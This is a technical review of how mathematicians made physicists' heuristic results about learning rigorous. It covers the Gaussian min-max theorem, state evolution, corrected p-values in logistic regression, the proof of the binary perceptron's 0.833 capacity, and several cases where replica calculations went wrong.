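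In *Variational Bounds for Perceptron Learning from Structured Data*, Camilli, Contucci and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a case without that symmetry. Their perceptron learns to separate two Gaussian clouds of points, and its loss function need not match the way the data were generated. They use the convexity of the loss and the penalty instead of symmetry to get upper and lower bounds that differ only in the order of two optimizations. When the order makes no difference, the bounds coincide and give an exact formula. Camilli and colleagues couldn't prove in general that the order makes no difference, but their numerical checks support this for common loss functions. The exact formula is therefore a conditional theorem for now, though anyone can test the condition for a particular loss.

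None of this explains why the replica method works. Talagrand calls it "witchcraft" but thinks there must be some deeper reason for its success.

### The Gaussian min-max theorem

Many learning problems can take the form

min over x, max over y of: yᵀGx + ψ(x, y)

where G is a matrix of independent standard Gaussian numbers, which stands for the data. The vector x describes the weights or the error in them, y comes from rewriting the loss function as a maximum, and ψ holds everything that does not involve G. The matrix makes the problem hard, because it ties every entry of x to every entry of y. The Gaussian min-max theorem relates this problem to a simpler one:

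min over x, max over y of: ‖x‖ gᵀy + ‖y‖ hᵀx + ψ(x, y)

with two Gaussian vectors g and h in place of the matrix. For 10,000 examples and 2,500 weights, this replaces 25 million random numbers with 12,500. More importantly, x and y now interact mainly through their lengths, and one can often solve what remains by hand.

This is Gordon's comparison theorem, from the 1980s. *The Gaussian Min-Max Theorem in the Presence of Convexity* (Thrampoulidis, Oymak and Hassibi, 2014) states it in terms of probabilities. The chance that the hard problem's value falls below a number c is at most twice the chance that the easy problem's value does. The paper illustrates this with the smallest singular value of G, the least factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The easy problem's value is then ‖g‖ − ‖h‖, which is close to √m − √n for an m × n matrix. With m = 10,000 and n = 2,500, this is 50, and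 the paper's bound guarantees that the smallest singular value is at least 44 with probability above 99.9%.

Gordon's theorem only bounds the hard problem's value from below. Mihailo Stojnic thought of combining it with convexity, and Thrampoulidis and colleagues showed in general that this bounds the value from above as well. So if the easy problem's value stays close to some number, the hard problem's value does too.

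In machine learning the loss and the penalty are often convex, so the result has many uses. In *Precise Error Analysis of Regularized M-estimators in High-dimensions*, Thrampoulidis, Abbasi and Hassibi (2016) applied it to methods that estimate an unknown vector from noisy linear measurements by minimizing a convex loss plus a convex penalty. They proved that the squared error converges to a value given by an optimization problem with only four scalar unknowns. Earlier papers had treated particular losses and penalties, and some relied on heuristic arguments and simulations. The 2016 theorem includes the earlier exact results as special cases and also covers losses with corners and noise with infinite variance. Someone with a new convex loss can therefore put it into the four-variable problem instead of devising another proof.

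### The proof of state evolution

A simple but incorrect justification for state evolution, the recursion that predicts the error of approximate message passing, assumes that the algorithm uses a new random matrix at every step. The matrix would then be independent of the current error, so multiplying the two would add up many small independent terms. By the central limit theorem, the result would be Gaussian noise with the variance that state evolution gives.

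The real algorithm uses the same matrix every time, so after the first step its estimates depend on the matrix. Bayati and Montanari (2010) point out in *The dynamics of message passing on dense graphs* that this dependence matters even in infinitely large systems. The popular iterative soft thresholding algorithm is approximate message passing without the correction term, and it does not follow state evolution at any size.

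Before the proof of state evolution, researchers relied on simulations. *Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing* (2009) noted that similar recursions were understood for sparse networks, where the connections around any point look like a tree. That explanation doesn't apply to the paper's problem, where every variable connects to every measurement, and the paper concluded that the success of state evolution "calls for new mathematical ideas".

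Bayati and Montanari proved that state evolution holds at every fixed step as the system grows, using an idea that Erwin Bolthausen had developed for spin glasses. After a few steps, the algorithm has multiplied the matrix by only a few vectors. Given the results, the rest of a Gaussian matrix is still random and independent of everything computed so far. The next product therefore splits into a part that the earlier results determine and a part that behaves as if the matrix were new. The correction term cancels the piece of the first part that would make the noise non-Gaussian.

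Their simplest example shows what the theorem can predict. Suppose the unknowns are Gaussian with variance 1, there are half as many measurements as unknowns, and the measurement noise has variance 0.1. With the best choice of function at each step, the recursion gives a mean squared error of 1 at the start, 0.68 after one step and 0.59 after two, before leveling off at 0.54.

The theorem covers a family of algorithms. One application was multi-user detection, in which a receiver separates signals that many phones send at once. Bayati and Montanari write that information theorists had published hundreds of papers on such problems using the replica method, following work by Toshiyuki Tanaka in 2002. Because the fixed points of state evolution match the replica-symmetric solutions in those papers, the theorem gave them a foundation and provided an analysis of an algorithm that reaches the predicted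 performance. The theorem requires the matrix entries to be independent and Gaussian. Bayati and Montanari expected the result to hold more widely but did not prove it.

### Standard statistics with many variables

Logistic regression estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as heart disease, from measurements, and is among the most widely used methods in medicine and the social sciences. For each variable, standard software reports an estimated effect and a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the variable had no effect. The formulas behind these numbers assume that the number of observations grows while the number of variables stays fixed. Textbooks often treat five or ten observations per variable as enough.

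Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, tested this with 4,000 simulated observations of 800 independent Gaussian variables, or five observations per variable. They changed the true effects between experiments but kept the overall signal strength the same.

| Quantity | Classical theory | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect divided by true effect | 1 | about 1.5 |
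| Standard deviation of the estimate for a variable with no effect | 2.66 | about 4.75 |
| How often such a variable has a p-value of 5% or less | 5% | 10.77% |
| How often it has a p-value of 0.01% or less | 0.01% | 0.136% |

The last row matters most in fields such as genetics, where researchers test thousands of variables and accept only very small p-values. False discoveries at that level are almost 14 times as common as they should be. The inflated effects also make predictions overconfident. If someone's true probability of disease is 88%, multiplying the log-odds by 1.5 gives a predicted probability of 95%.

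Sur and Candès then derived a system of three equations in three unknowns that describes the high-dimensional limit. In their proof, they build an approximate message passing algorithm that tracks the logistic regression estimate, and they analyze it with state evolution. They also compare the fit with the one obtained after leaving out a single observation or variable. For the experiments in the table, the equations give an inflation factor of 1.499, a standard deviation of 4.744, and the correct rescaling for the test behind the p-values. With 8,000 observations and 800 variables, the corrected p-values fell at or below 5% in 5.01% of cases and at or below 0.01% in 0.008%. The predictions were also accurate for simulated genetic data, in which each variable takes only the values 0, 1 and 2.

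To use the correction on real data, one needs the strength of the signal, which Sur and Candès estimate with a version of the perceptron's capacity. If a flat boundary separates all the yes cases from all the no cases, logistic regression has no finite best-fitting coefficients. When the outcome is unrelated to the variables, the data become separable in this way below two observations per variable, which is the capacity α = 2 that Cover found. A stronger signal makes the data separable even with more observations per variable. Sur and Candès therefore take smaller and smaller random subsamples until the data become separable, and calculate the signal strength from the number of observations per variable at that point.

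Physicists could in principle have found the inflation factor earlier, since Kabashima's 2008 formula covers convex generalized linear models, including logistic regression. Simulations could also have revealed the failure. Sur and Candès added the distributions of individual coefficients and of the test statistic, which are needed to correct p-values, and a procedure that statisticians could apply. Their proof establishes conditions under which the procedure is valid, although real variables rarely meet its assumption that they are independent and Gaussian.

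### Guarantees at a given size

Some proofs give guarantees for systems of finite size. An early example, *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics* (1996), by David Haussler, Michael Kearns, Sebastian Seung and Naftali Tishby, took its main idea from physics. The standard bounds in learning theory held for every possible distribution of inputs, which made them too loose to show the sudden drops in error that physicists had predicted. Haussler and colleagues instead assumed a known input distribution and a finite set of candidate rules. As physicists do, they sorted the candidates by error rate and weighed the number at each rate against the chance that a given one fits the data.

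The binary teacher–student perceptron shows how this works. A candidate that differs from the teacher in k of its N weights has overlap 1 − 2k/N with it, and the number of such candidates is the binomial coefficient C(N, k). Each one must agree with the teacher on all P examples to survive. So the probability that any wrong candidate survives is at most

Σ C(N, k) · [ 1 − arccos(1 − 2k/N)/π ]^P, summed over k from 1 to N

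As N grows, this sum goes to zero if there are more than about 1.448 examples per weight. The replica calculation puts the threshold at 1.245, so the bound is about 16% too high. But the argument is elementary and applies to networks of every size. It also showed that a finite number of examples per weight is enough for perfect generalization, two decades before anyone proved the exact formula. For a network with 100 weights and 200 examples, the sum is about 0.00024, so the chance that any wrong candidate fits the data is less than one in 4,000.

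Recent work gives finite-size bounds for state evolution. Celentano, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *State evolution beyond first-order methods I*, study algorithms that mix two kinds of steps. A first-order step multiplies by the data matrix and applies a function, as gradient descent does. A saddle step solves a whole optimization problem, as some more stable methods do. If all T steps are first-order and there are n examples, the difference between the algorithm and its prediction is, with probability at least 1 − p, no more than

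C · (T!)² · √( log(10T²/p) / n )

where C depends on the problem. The bound shows that the error shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of n, apart from the constants. As an error bar for practical use it is weak. With a million examples and p = 5%, the factor that multiplies C is about 0.1 after three steps and 42 after five. The guarantee for saddle steps gets worse with each one, which Celentano and colleagues attribute to their method of proof and not to the algorithms. But part of the limitation is real. They give an example of an unstable first-order algorithm for which no prediction of this kind can stay accurate once the number of steps reaches the order of log n.

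Simulations suggest that typical errors are much smaller. In one of Sur and Candès's tests, with ten observations per variable, the theory predicted an inflation factor of 1.1678. They measured 1.1703 with 2,000 observations and 1.1681 with 8,000. For that model, the simulation gives more information about the size of the error than a general theorem could. The theorem is more useful for algorithms and data sizes that nobody has simulated.

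### Where the tools came from, and whether they needed proof

Only some of these tools began in physics. Gordon's theorem came from probability theory, independently of the replica method. Guerra and Toninelli invented interpolation to prove results about a physical model, but Guerra could build the right hierarchy of random fields only because Parisi had already found the answer. State evolution started as a heuristic calculation, and the technique that proved it came from rigorous work on spin glasses. Physicists also supplied problems that mathematicians wanted to work on. According to the University of Oxford's *Michel Talagrand*, Gardner's results on the perceptron included geometric facts unknown to pure mathematicians, which drew Talagrand to the subject.

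Interpolation and the min-max theorem are methods of proof, so it makes little sense to ask whether they would have spread without proof. The question does make sense for state evolution, and there the evidence partly favors the skeptics. Information theorists used replica formulas in hundreds of papers without waiting for a theorem. Approximate message passing attracted users because of its results in simulations, but Bayati and Montanari's proof followed so quickly that nobody can tell how far the method would have spread without it.

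Statisticians seem to have needed more than physicists' formulas. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026) lists statistical physics among the fields whose ideas produced methods that stay reliable with many variables. It also describes a shift in statistics toward finite-sample guarantees and toward limits in which data and variables grow together. A physicist's formula for the infinite-size limit fits the latter but provides no finite-sample guarantee. Proof may have mattered for recognition within physics too. Scientific American's *Mathematician Who Tamed Randomness Wins Abel Prize* credits Talagrand's work with helping Parisi win the Nobel Prize in 2021, though Parisi's formula had by then guided physicists for four decades.

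The clearest advantage of proved results is that people can combine them without adding unproved assumptions. Celentano and colleagues built their theorem by applying Gordon's inequality repeatedly and combining it with Bolthausen's technique, two results from different fields and decades. In the same year, Okajima and Takahashi used the replica method to predict the behavior of a similar algorithm. Their calculation shows that physicists can study such problems without a proof, but any longer argument that uses their formula also depends on its unproved assumptions.

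## The capacity of the binary perceptron, from prediction to proof

In 1989 Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard predicted that a perceptron with binary weights can store about 0.833 random examples per weight. Mathematicians finished proving this in July 2026. The proved value matches the prediction, which fits the view that proofs confirm what physicists already knew. The proof also required methods that did not exist in 1989, and mathematicians have since used some of them on other problems.

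The binary perceptron, which mathematicians usually call the Ising perceptron, has N weights, each +1 or −1, so its possible weight vectors are the 2^N corners of an N-dimensional cube. Each example removes the corners on one side of a random plane through the center. The capacity is the largest ratio α = P/N at which, when N is large, some corner almost surely remains after P examples.

### An impossible first answer

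In 1988 Gardner and Bernard Derrida applied the replica-symmetric calculation to binary weights and got a capacity of 4/π, or about 1.27. They defined the capacity as the point where the typical overlap q reaches 1, as in the spherical case.

Two equations determine q and a second unknown, r. The first, q = ∫ tanh²(z√r) Dz, describes a single weight and implies that r grows like (2/π)/(1 − q)² as q approaches 1. The second describes a single example and implies that r grows like (α/2)/(1 − q)². Both can hold in this limit only if α = 4/π. *Uniqueness of Replica-symmetric Saddle Point for Ising Perceptron* (2025) proves that the two equations have no solution when α exceeds 4/π. It also gives the corresponding limit for any margin κ, which is always 2/π times Gardner's capacity for the sphere.

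A short calculation shows that the capacity cannot be 4/π. Any given corner survives a random cut with probability one half, so the expected number of corners that survive all P cuts is 2^N · 2^(−P) = 2^(N−P). The probability that at least one corner survives is at most this number, which for 100 weights and 127 examples is 2^(−27), less than one in a hundred million. The capacity therefore cannot exceed 1. Counting labelings gives the same bound, because 2^N weight vectors can produce at most 2^N of the 2^P possible labelings of the inputs.

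### The point where the entropy vanishes

Krauth and Mézard kept the replica-symmetric formula but placed the capacity where its entropy s reaches zero, because a negative entropy would mean fewer than one solution. In the notation used earlier, the version that Franchini, Concetti and Bardella (2026), in *The Constructive Cavity Method for the Ising Perceptron*, derive without replicas is

s = ∫ log(2 cosh(z√r)) Dz − r(1 − q)/2 + α ∫ log H(z√(q/(1 − q))) Dz

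When s reaches zero, q is about 0.564 and r is about 2.576. The terms without α add up to 0.9054 and the last integral is −1.0868, so α is 0.9054/1.0868, or about 0.833.

The overlap of 0.564 explains why the spherical criterion failed. Just below capacity, two typical solutions still differ in about 22% of their weights. The solutions disappear while they are far apart, so waiting for q to reach 1 means following the formula well past the point where it has stopped describing anything. As α approaches 4/π, its entropy falls to minus infinity. (Whether an algorithm can find the solutions is a separate question: Straziota, Demyanenko and colleagues (2025), in *Generative diffusion for perceptron problems*, describe typical solutions as isolated and conjecturally out of reach.)

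The entropy argument shows that the replica-symmetric formula must be wrong above 0.833, but not that it is right below. Replica symmetry could in principle have broken at a smaller value, and the true capacity could then have been lower. The solution passes the stability check, which is evidence against this but does not rule it out. A proof had to establish that solutions exist right up to 0.833 and that none exist beyond it.

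### Why averages fail at every α

Ten years after the prediction, mathematicians had proved only that the capacity was more than zero and less than one. Jeong Han Kim and James Roche in 1998, and Talagrand in 1999, showed that it lies between γ and 1 − γ for some positive constant γ. In 2000 Talagrand also proved the replica formula for a softened version of the problem, in which violating a constraint carries only a small penalty. Bolthausen, Nakajima and colleagues, in *Gardner formula for Ising perceptron models at small densities*, later extended such results to a wider class of constraints, but only when there are few examples per weight.

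The standard tool for thresholds of this kind is a pair of averages. If the expected number of solutions E[Z] goes to zero, there are almost surely none. If E[Z²] is not much larger than E[Z]², there is a solution with a probability that stays above zero, because

P(Z > 0) ≥ E[Z]² / E[Z²].

Neither half gives 0.833 here. The expected number of solutions goes to zero only above α = 1. With 1,000 weights and 900 examples, the expected number is 2^100, or about 10^30, even though almost every large data set at that ratio has no solution. As on the sphere, a few exceptional data sets dominate the average.

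The second half fails even at small α. Two corners with overlap R both survive a random cut with probability ¼ · (1 + (2/π) arcsin R). For small positive R, the logarithm of this probability rises in proportion to R, while the logarithm of the number of such pairs falls only in proportion to R². Correlated pairs therefore dominate E[Z²] at every α > 0. At α = 0.5, for example, pairs with an overlap of about 0.27 make E[Z²] larger than E[Z]² by a factor of roughly e^(0.043N). The inequality then gives only an exponentially small lower bound on the probability that a solution exists.

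*Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* (Huang, 2024) traces both failures to the center of the solution set, which is the average of all solutions. Every constraint favors one side of the cube, so the center lies well away from the origin, in a direction that depends on the data. Rare data sets with an unusual center dominate both averages.

A symmetric version of the model avoids the problem. It requires the absolute value of the weighted sum, divided by √N, to stay below some κ, so −w is a solution whenever w is, and the center is at the origin. The two averages then usually suffice. The capacity is the point where the expected number of solutions stops growing, about 1.816 for κ = 1. Mathematicians proved that formula in 2021, within two years of the paper that introduced the model.

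### The lower bound

Ding and Sun (2018), in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron*, deal with the moving center by estimating it first. They run approximate message passing on the data for a fixed number of steps, and its estimates approach the center. As in the proof of state evolution, the rest of the data matrix is still Gaussian given those estimates, so they can recompute the averages with the center held fixed.

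They also count only solutions that have a prescribed position relative to the estimates. The lower bound remains valid because it needs only one counted solution. This restriction makes the second average manageable because everything then depends on one number, λ, which measures how similar two counted solutions are after their common center is subtracted. λ is 0 for unrelated solutions and 1 for identical ones.

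The proof still depends on a condition on an explicit function S(λ). At the predicted capacity, S(λ) is the exponential rate, per weight, at which the number of pairs with similarity λ grows relative to the number of unrelated pairs. It is zero at λ = 0 by definition and at λ = 1 because the entropy vanishes at the predicted capacity. Ding and Sun assume that it is negative everywhere else. If it is, unrelated pairs dominate, and for every α below the predicted value, solutions exist with a probability that stays above zero as N grows.

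Showing that the probability of having a solution stays above zero is weaker than showing that a solution almost surely exists. Xu (2019), in *Sharp threshold for the Ising perceptron model*, closed most of this gap by proving that the probability drops from near one to near zero over a range of α that shrinks, relative to α, as N grows. If the probability is bounded away from zero at one value of α, it must then be close to one slightly below that value. Xu's theorem is for inputs of ±1 and Ding and Sun's is for Gaussian inputs, so the two could not be combined directly until Shuta Nakajima and Nike Sun proved a sharp threshold for both types of input, at the same location.

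Xu's theorem implies almost nothing about actual networks. It bounds the relative width of the drop by (log log N)^(−1/10), which is informative only when it is below one half. That requires log log N to exceed 1,024, and no physical system could be that large. The theorem therefore narrowed the derivation gap without narrowing the finite-size gap.

### The upper bound

Above the capacity, a proof has to rule out every corner of the hypercube, so it can no longer ignore inconvenient solutions. With Ding and Sun's method, counting solutions then requires optimizing over as many variables as the algorithm has steps, and nobody knows how to solve that problem in general.

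In the real problem, the random data determine the center. Huang instead chooses a center first, then draws data for which it satisfies the Thouless–Anderson–Palmer equations, which physicists use to describe the center. These equations are linear in the data, so the data remain Gaussian. In this planted model, the expected number of solutions depends on only two variables.

The hard part is to show that conclusions about the planted model carry over to the real one. Huang proves that any event has a real probability of at most

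C · √(its largest probability in the planted model) + e^(−cN),

where C and c are constants. So if solutions almost never exist in the planted model, they almost never exist in the real one. The inequality depends on the equations having, on average, only one solution in the relevant region. If there were exponentially many candidate centers, choosing one in advance would distort the probabilities. Physicists had expected a single center, because they expected the model to be replica symmetric. Huang proved as much of this as the argument needs, for a slightly perturbed version of the equations.

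Huang's theorem also assumes that, at the predicted capacity, a function S(λ₁, λ₂) is not positive anywhere in the plane. This function gives the exponential rate for the number of solutions in a given position relative to the planted center, and it is zero at (1, 0), where typical solutions would sit. If it were positive at some other point, the average count would still include exponentially many solutions in an unusual position, and the argument would fail.

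So from 2024 the proof of the prediction depended on two conditional theorems. That year Dylan Altschuler and Konstantin Tikhomirov proved the best unconditional upper bound, 0.847, which is less than 2% above the prediction. The unconditional lower bound was still an unspecified positive constant. If either condition had turned out to be false, half of the proof would have been missing, but 0.833 could still have been correct.

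### Why a plot could not settle the conditions

Both functions are explicit and easy to plot, and the plots looked right. Ding and Sun said they had checked their function with numerical integration packages that don't guarantee error bounds, and that they planned a rigorous check for a later version. The theorem in the journal version (Ding and Sun, 2025) still had a condition.

A plot samples finitely many points, while the conditions must hold at every point on an interval and, in Huang's case, on an infinite plane. Small errors matter because the functions are exponents that get multiplied by the number of weights. With 100,000 weights, a value of +0.001 on a stretch too narrow to see would become a factor of e^100. Both functions also have to touch zero, and close enough to those points the true value is smaller than any fixed numerical error, so a computed negative value there doesn't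 prove that the function is negative.

In July 2026 Shmalo verified both conditions with interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a small interval certain to contain it and rounds outward at every operation. If the input is a whole range of λ and the resulting interval lies entirely below zero, the function is negative throughout that range. Covering the line or the plane with such ranges reduces a question about infinitely many points to a finite list of inequalities.

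This does not work near the zeros, because the computed interval always includes some positive numbers. For Ding and Sun's function near λ = 0, Shmalo verified that the second derivative is negative from −0.03 to 0.05. Since the function and its slope are both exactly zero at λ = 0, the function is negative elsewhere in that range. Values close to λ = 1 needed a separate argument.

Huang's function required more work. Shmalo first changed coordinates to turn the infinite plane into a bounded convex region, then used a program to cover most of that region with 3,321 cells and prove that the function is negative on each. Near the maximum, Shmalo used an upper bound on the function that is also zero and flat at the maximum, and proved that this bound bends downward along every straight ray from that point. This step used 16,543 pieces.

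The check showed that some of the constants in the preprint of Ding and Sun's paper fail when evaluated in interval arithmetic, and Shmalo supplied a corrected argument. The mistake was in the numerical verification, which Ding and Sun had never presented as rigorous, and it did not affect their conditional theorem or the predicted capacity. But a reader of the preprint could have assumed that those constants were the safe part of the work.

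Shmalo's own programs also had errors. One used an invalid formula for the error of a numerical integral, which made the intervals too narrow, and another had a plus sign instead of a minus. Interval arithmetic could not detect either mistake, because it guarantees the arithmetic but doesn't check that the formulas are right. Comparisons with independent calculations exposed both, and Shmalo corrected them before the final runs. Two AI systems, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Codex, produced most of the resulting computer-assisted proof under Shmalo's supervision.

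### What 37 years of work changed

The proof places the capacity between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600, so anyone who used 0.833 in 1990 had the right value to three decimal places. For this one number, it is hard to dispute the view that proofs confirm what physicists knew. The wrong answer of 4/π lasted about a year, until a two-line counting argument that physicists could do themselves ruled it out.

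The extra digits are easy to obtain, since a computer can solve the two equations for q and r in seconds. But the proof guarantees them, whereas the theorem on the teacher–student version gives no such guarantee for its threshold.

The proofs added more certainty about the lower bound on the capacity than about the upper bound. No one doubted that the capacity is below 1. The claim that solutions exist all the way up to 0.833 depended on replica symmetry holding until the entropy reached zero, which was where the physicists' evidence was weakest. Ding and Sun's 2018 theorem addressed exactly this claim. Someone who trusted their plots could have considered the question practically settled from then on, and the next eight years of work would have changed that view very little.

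The proof also covers more kinds of input than the original calculation, in which Krauth and Mézard used inputs of ±1. The theorem now holds for any independent inputs from a single distribution with mean zero, variance one and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, because Nakajima and Sun showed that the threshold is the same for all of them, as physicists had expected. It does not cover images or text, whose inputs are strongly correlated, so the gap between the model and real data is about as large as it was in 1989.

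The methods are the strongest evidence for the other view. Bolthausen independently developed the same conditioning idea for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, where it gives an alternative to interpolation at high temperature. Huang, Andrea Montanari and Huy Tuan Pham used a planted center to analyze an algorithm that samples from another family of spin glasses. Neither application depends on the value 0.833, and computing that value more accurately would not have led anyone to these methods.

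Krauth and Mézard's formula gives a capacity for every margin κ, but so far it has been proved unconditionally only for κ = 0. Huang's general theorem requires several numerical conditions that depend on κ, so they must be checked separately for each margin.

Work on the softened problem has moved faster. In a preprint of September 2026, OpenAI gave a formula for the free energy of the binary perceptron that allows Parisi's full hierarchy and so does not assume replica symmetry. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a public repository of such results, produced by an internal model. Franchini and colleagues then derived the same expression with their version of the cavity method, for constraints that are positive mixtures of exponentials. They obtain the Krauth–Mézard formula by substituting the hard constraint, which lies outside that class, into the result.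 This substitution is the kind of calculation physicists made in 1989, and for κ = 0 it can now be checked against a theorem.

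## Wrong results, hidden assumptions and boundary cases

Physicists quickly corrected the capacity of 4/π for the binary perceptron. Other errors in heuristic calculations took longer to find, and some still have no complete correction. In the five cases below, most of the problems came from assumptions that look harmless, such as treating quantities as independent because no two of them are correlated. None came from continuing n from whole numbers to zero, the step of the replica method that looks most suspicious.

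### Committee machines and a counting bound

A committee machine is a two-layer network whose output is the majority vote of an odd number K of perceptrons. *Activation function dependence of the storage capacity of treelike neural networks* (2020) describes the tree version, in which each perceptron has its own N/K inputs, so the network has N weights in total.

Here the replica-symmetric capacity is 1 divided by the average squared change needed to correct the majority vote on a new example. Each hidden unit has a random Gaussian sum. If the majority has the wrong sign, the vote is corrected by moving some of the wrong sums to zero, chosen to make the total squared change as small as possible. With a single unit, the sum is wrong half the time and its mean square is 1, so the average change is 1/2 and the capacity is 2, as Cover proved. With three units, exactly two sums are wrong with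 probability 3/8, and moving the one closer to zero takes an average squared change of 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.363. All three are wrong with probability 1/8, and moving the two closest to zero takes about 0.897. The overall average is 0.248, which gives a capacity of 4.02. *Replica Symmetry Breaking and the Kuhn-Tucker Cavity Method* reports the same value.

In a large committee of K hidden units, a wrong majority is typically short by about √K votes, and many units have sums so close to zero that small weight changes can correct the vote. The replica-symmetric capacity therefore grows like √K and is about 40 for 101 hidden units.

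That is far too high. In *Bounds on the learning capacity of some multi-layer networks* (1989), Graeme Mitchison and Richard Durbin had shown that a fully connected network with n inputs, h hidden units and one output can store at most n·t·log t examples, where t = 1 + h. A similar count works for the tree version. Cover's formula counts the ways one hidden unit can split P examples into two classes. Multiplying the counts for all K hidden units gives the number of possible patterns of hidden outputs, and each pattern produces only one labeling. Once this product falls below 2^P, the network cannot produce most labelings. With 101 hidden units, that happens just below 12 examples per weight. For large K the limit grows like log₂K, so the replica-symmetric formula must eventually exceed it.

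The bound does not reveal the error in small committees. For three hidden units the bound is about 5.42, and 4.02 is below it. But calculations with one step of replica symmetry breaking suggest that 4.02 is also too high. *Replica Symmetry Breaking and the Kuhn-Tucker Cavity Method* gives about 3.0, and *Correlations between hidden units in multilayer neural networks and replica symmetry breaking* gives 3.14. These values differ by almost 5%, so a better ansatz did not immediately settle the number.

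Replica symmetry fails because different patterns of hidden-unit outputs can produce the same final output, which splits the solutions into separate regions. *Correlations between hidden units in multilayer neural networks and replica symmetry breaking* also examined a machine that outputs +1 only if every hidden unit does. Only one pattern of hidden-unit outputs then gives +1, the corresponding solutions form a convex region, and the calculation showed no symmetry breaking.

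Physicists found the large-K correction by counting the patterns of hidden outputs the network can realize. *Statistical Physics of Feedforward Neural Networks* notes that this approach gave the committee machine's capacity before the standard calculation with broken symmetry did. For the tree version, *Learning and generalization theories of large committee-machines* obtains (16/π)√(ln K), which grows more slowly than the bound. For the fully connected version, *The Storage Capacity of a Fully-Connected Committee Machine* (Xiong, Kwon and Oh, 1997) finds a capacity proportional to K√(ln K) examples per input, which also stays within the bound. These corrections are heuristic too. Rigorous work on the tree version continued much later with the upper bounds in *Capacity of the treelike sign perceptrons neural networks with one hidden layer* (2023).

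### The product of two large matrices

In 2016 Yoshiyuki Kabashima and four colleagues published a replica solution for matrix factorization. In this problem, an observer sees a noisy version of the product of two unknown random matrices, F (m × n) and X (n × p), and tries to recover both. Learning a dictionary of basic image features from many images is one example. If n stays fixed while m and p grow, the product has low rank, and mathematicians have proved what an observer can recover. Kabashima and his colleagues let all three dimensions grow in proportion, which is called the extensive-rank case.

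Their calculation assumes that the entries of the product,

Z_μl = (1/√n) · Σ F_μi X_il, summed over i from 1 to n,

are jointly Gaussian. Each entry is a sum of many independent terms, so by itself it is close to Gaussian, and any two different entries have zero correlation. But the product has on the order of n² entries, and the usual central limit theorem does not cover so many sums at once.

Maillard, Krzakala and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbative construction of mean-field equations in extensive-rank matrix factorization and denoising*, showed the failure by multiplying the four entries where two rows and two columns cross. If the entries were jointly Gaussian and uncorrelated, this product would average zero. But for every i, it contains a term in which each of the four underlying numbers appears squared. If those numbers have unit variance, each of these n terms averages 1, and the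 prefactor 1/n² makes the product's average 1/n.

An average of 1/n matters here because the number of such rectangles grows like n⁴. When all three dimensions are 1,000, there are about 10¹² ordered choices of rows and columns, each contributing 0.001 on average, so the sum is about 10⁹. The sum divided by n³ tends to (m/n)²(p/n)², whereas the Gaussian assumption gives zero.

Maillard and colleagues then rebuilt the calculation as an expansion in the strength of the interactions. Stopping at second order reproduces the 2016 equations. When the data are a noisy version of the product of X and its transpose, the third-order term does not become negligible as the matrices grow. When the product has two different factors, the first neglected term appears at fourth order.

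They tested this on an easier problem that has an exact solution. X has Gaussian entries, the noise is Gaussian, and the observer only needs to remove the noise from the product, not recover X. The 2016 approximation then amounts to estimating each entry separately. If the noise is as strong as the signal, this leaves a mean squared error of 0.5 per entry, whatever the shape of X. For a square X, the exact formula gives about 0.444, because the best estimator also uses the relations between entries. An existing algorithm for this problem, run on matrices with 3,000 rows, matched the exact curves. When X had far fewer rows than columns, adding the third-order term brought the expansion much closer to the exact curves, but a gap remained.

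Krzakala, Marc Mézard and Zdeborová, three of the 2016 paper's five authors, also co-wrote the correction, where they say they recognized the flaw in 2017. In his 2018 doctoral thesis, Christian Schmidt showed that the approximation fails in the Gaussian case, but the repair he proposed was not exact either. The exact solution relies on a formula for matrix integrals that Andrei Matytsin derived in 1994, so the test was available from the start. Meanwhile, other groups used the same approximation in message-passing algorithms, and Maillard and colleagues conclude that the performance predictions for those algorithms are not exact.

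This case supports the view that physicists correct themselves, but the correction was slow and is still incomplete. Maillard and colleagues tried simple ways of iterating their third-order equations, but the iterations either diverged or converged to a useless solution. Pourkamali and Macris (2023), in *Bayesian Extensive-Rank Matrix Factorization with Rotational Invariant Priors*, wrote that the extensive-rank problem still had no solid theory. They used another replica calculation to derive estimators for a version in which one factor is symmetric, and checked them numerically against ideal estimators that use the true matrices.

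### When Gaussian features give the wrong error

Gaussian equivalence is a similar assumption about the inputs to a learning problem. Many theories describe a model that turns each input x into p features and fits a linear function of them. In the random features model, for example, each feature is a nonlinear function of a random weighted sum of the d components of x. Theorists replace these features and the quantity that determines the labels with Gaussian variables that have matching means and covariances, so that they can apply tools such as the Gaussian min-max theorem.

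Mathematicians have proved Gaussian equivalence for random features when the numbers of features and examples grow in proportion to d, and simulations support it for trained networks and real data. But Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* that when both numbers grow like d², it predicts the wrong errors if the target depends on only a few directions in the input space and either the training loss or the test loss is not quadratic.

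Their simplest example uses every polynomial feature of degree two, xᵢxⱼ and (xᵢ² − 1)/√2, where the inputs are independent standard Gaussians. After a suitable rotation of the inputs, any target that is linear in these features has the form

f(x) = Σ bᵢ (gᵢ² − 1)/√2,

where the gᵢ are again independent standard Gaussians and the squares of the coefficients bᵢ add up to 1. If the coefficients are all small, f is a sum of many small independent terms and is close to Gaussian. A target with random coefficients behaves this way: in 50 dimensions its largest bᵢ is only about 0.28. If the target depends on a single direction, one coefficient is 1 and the others are 0. Then f = (g² − 1)/√2, which is never below −0.71 and is negative 68% of the time. Both targets have mean 0 and variance 1, and both lead to the same Gaussian model.

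Wen and colleagues show that when ridge regression, which uses a squared loss, fits one of these targets, f, its prediction behaves like a·f + b·G, where G is an independent Gaussian and a and b depend on the amount of data. The mean squared error on test data is therefore (1 − a)² + b² for both targets. The error rates can still differ if the prediction is scored only on whether its sign matches the target's. When a = b, the Gaussian model gives an error rate of 25%, but the true error rate for the target that depends on one direction is about 28.7%.

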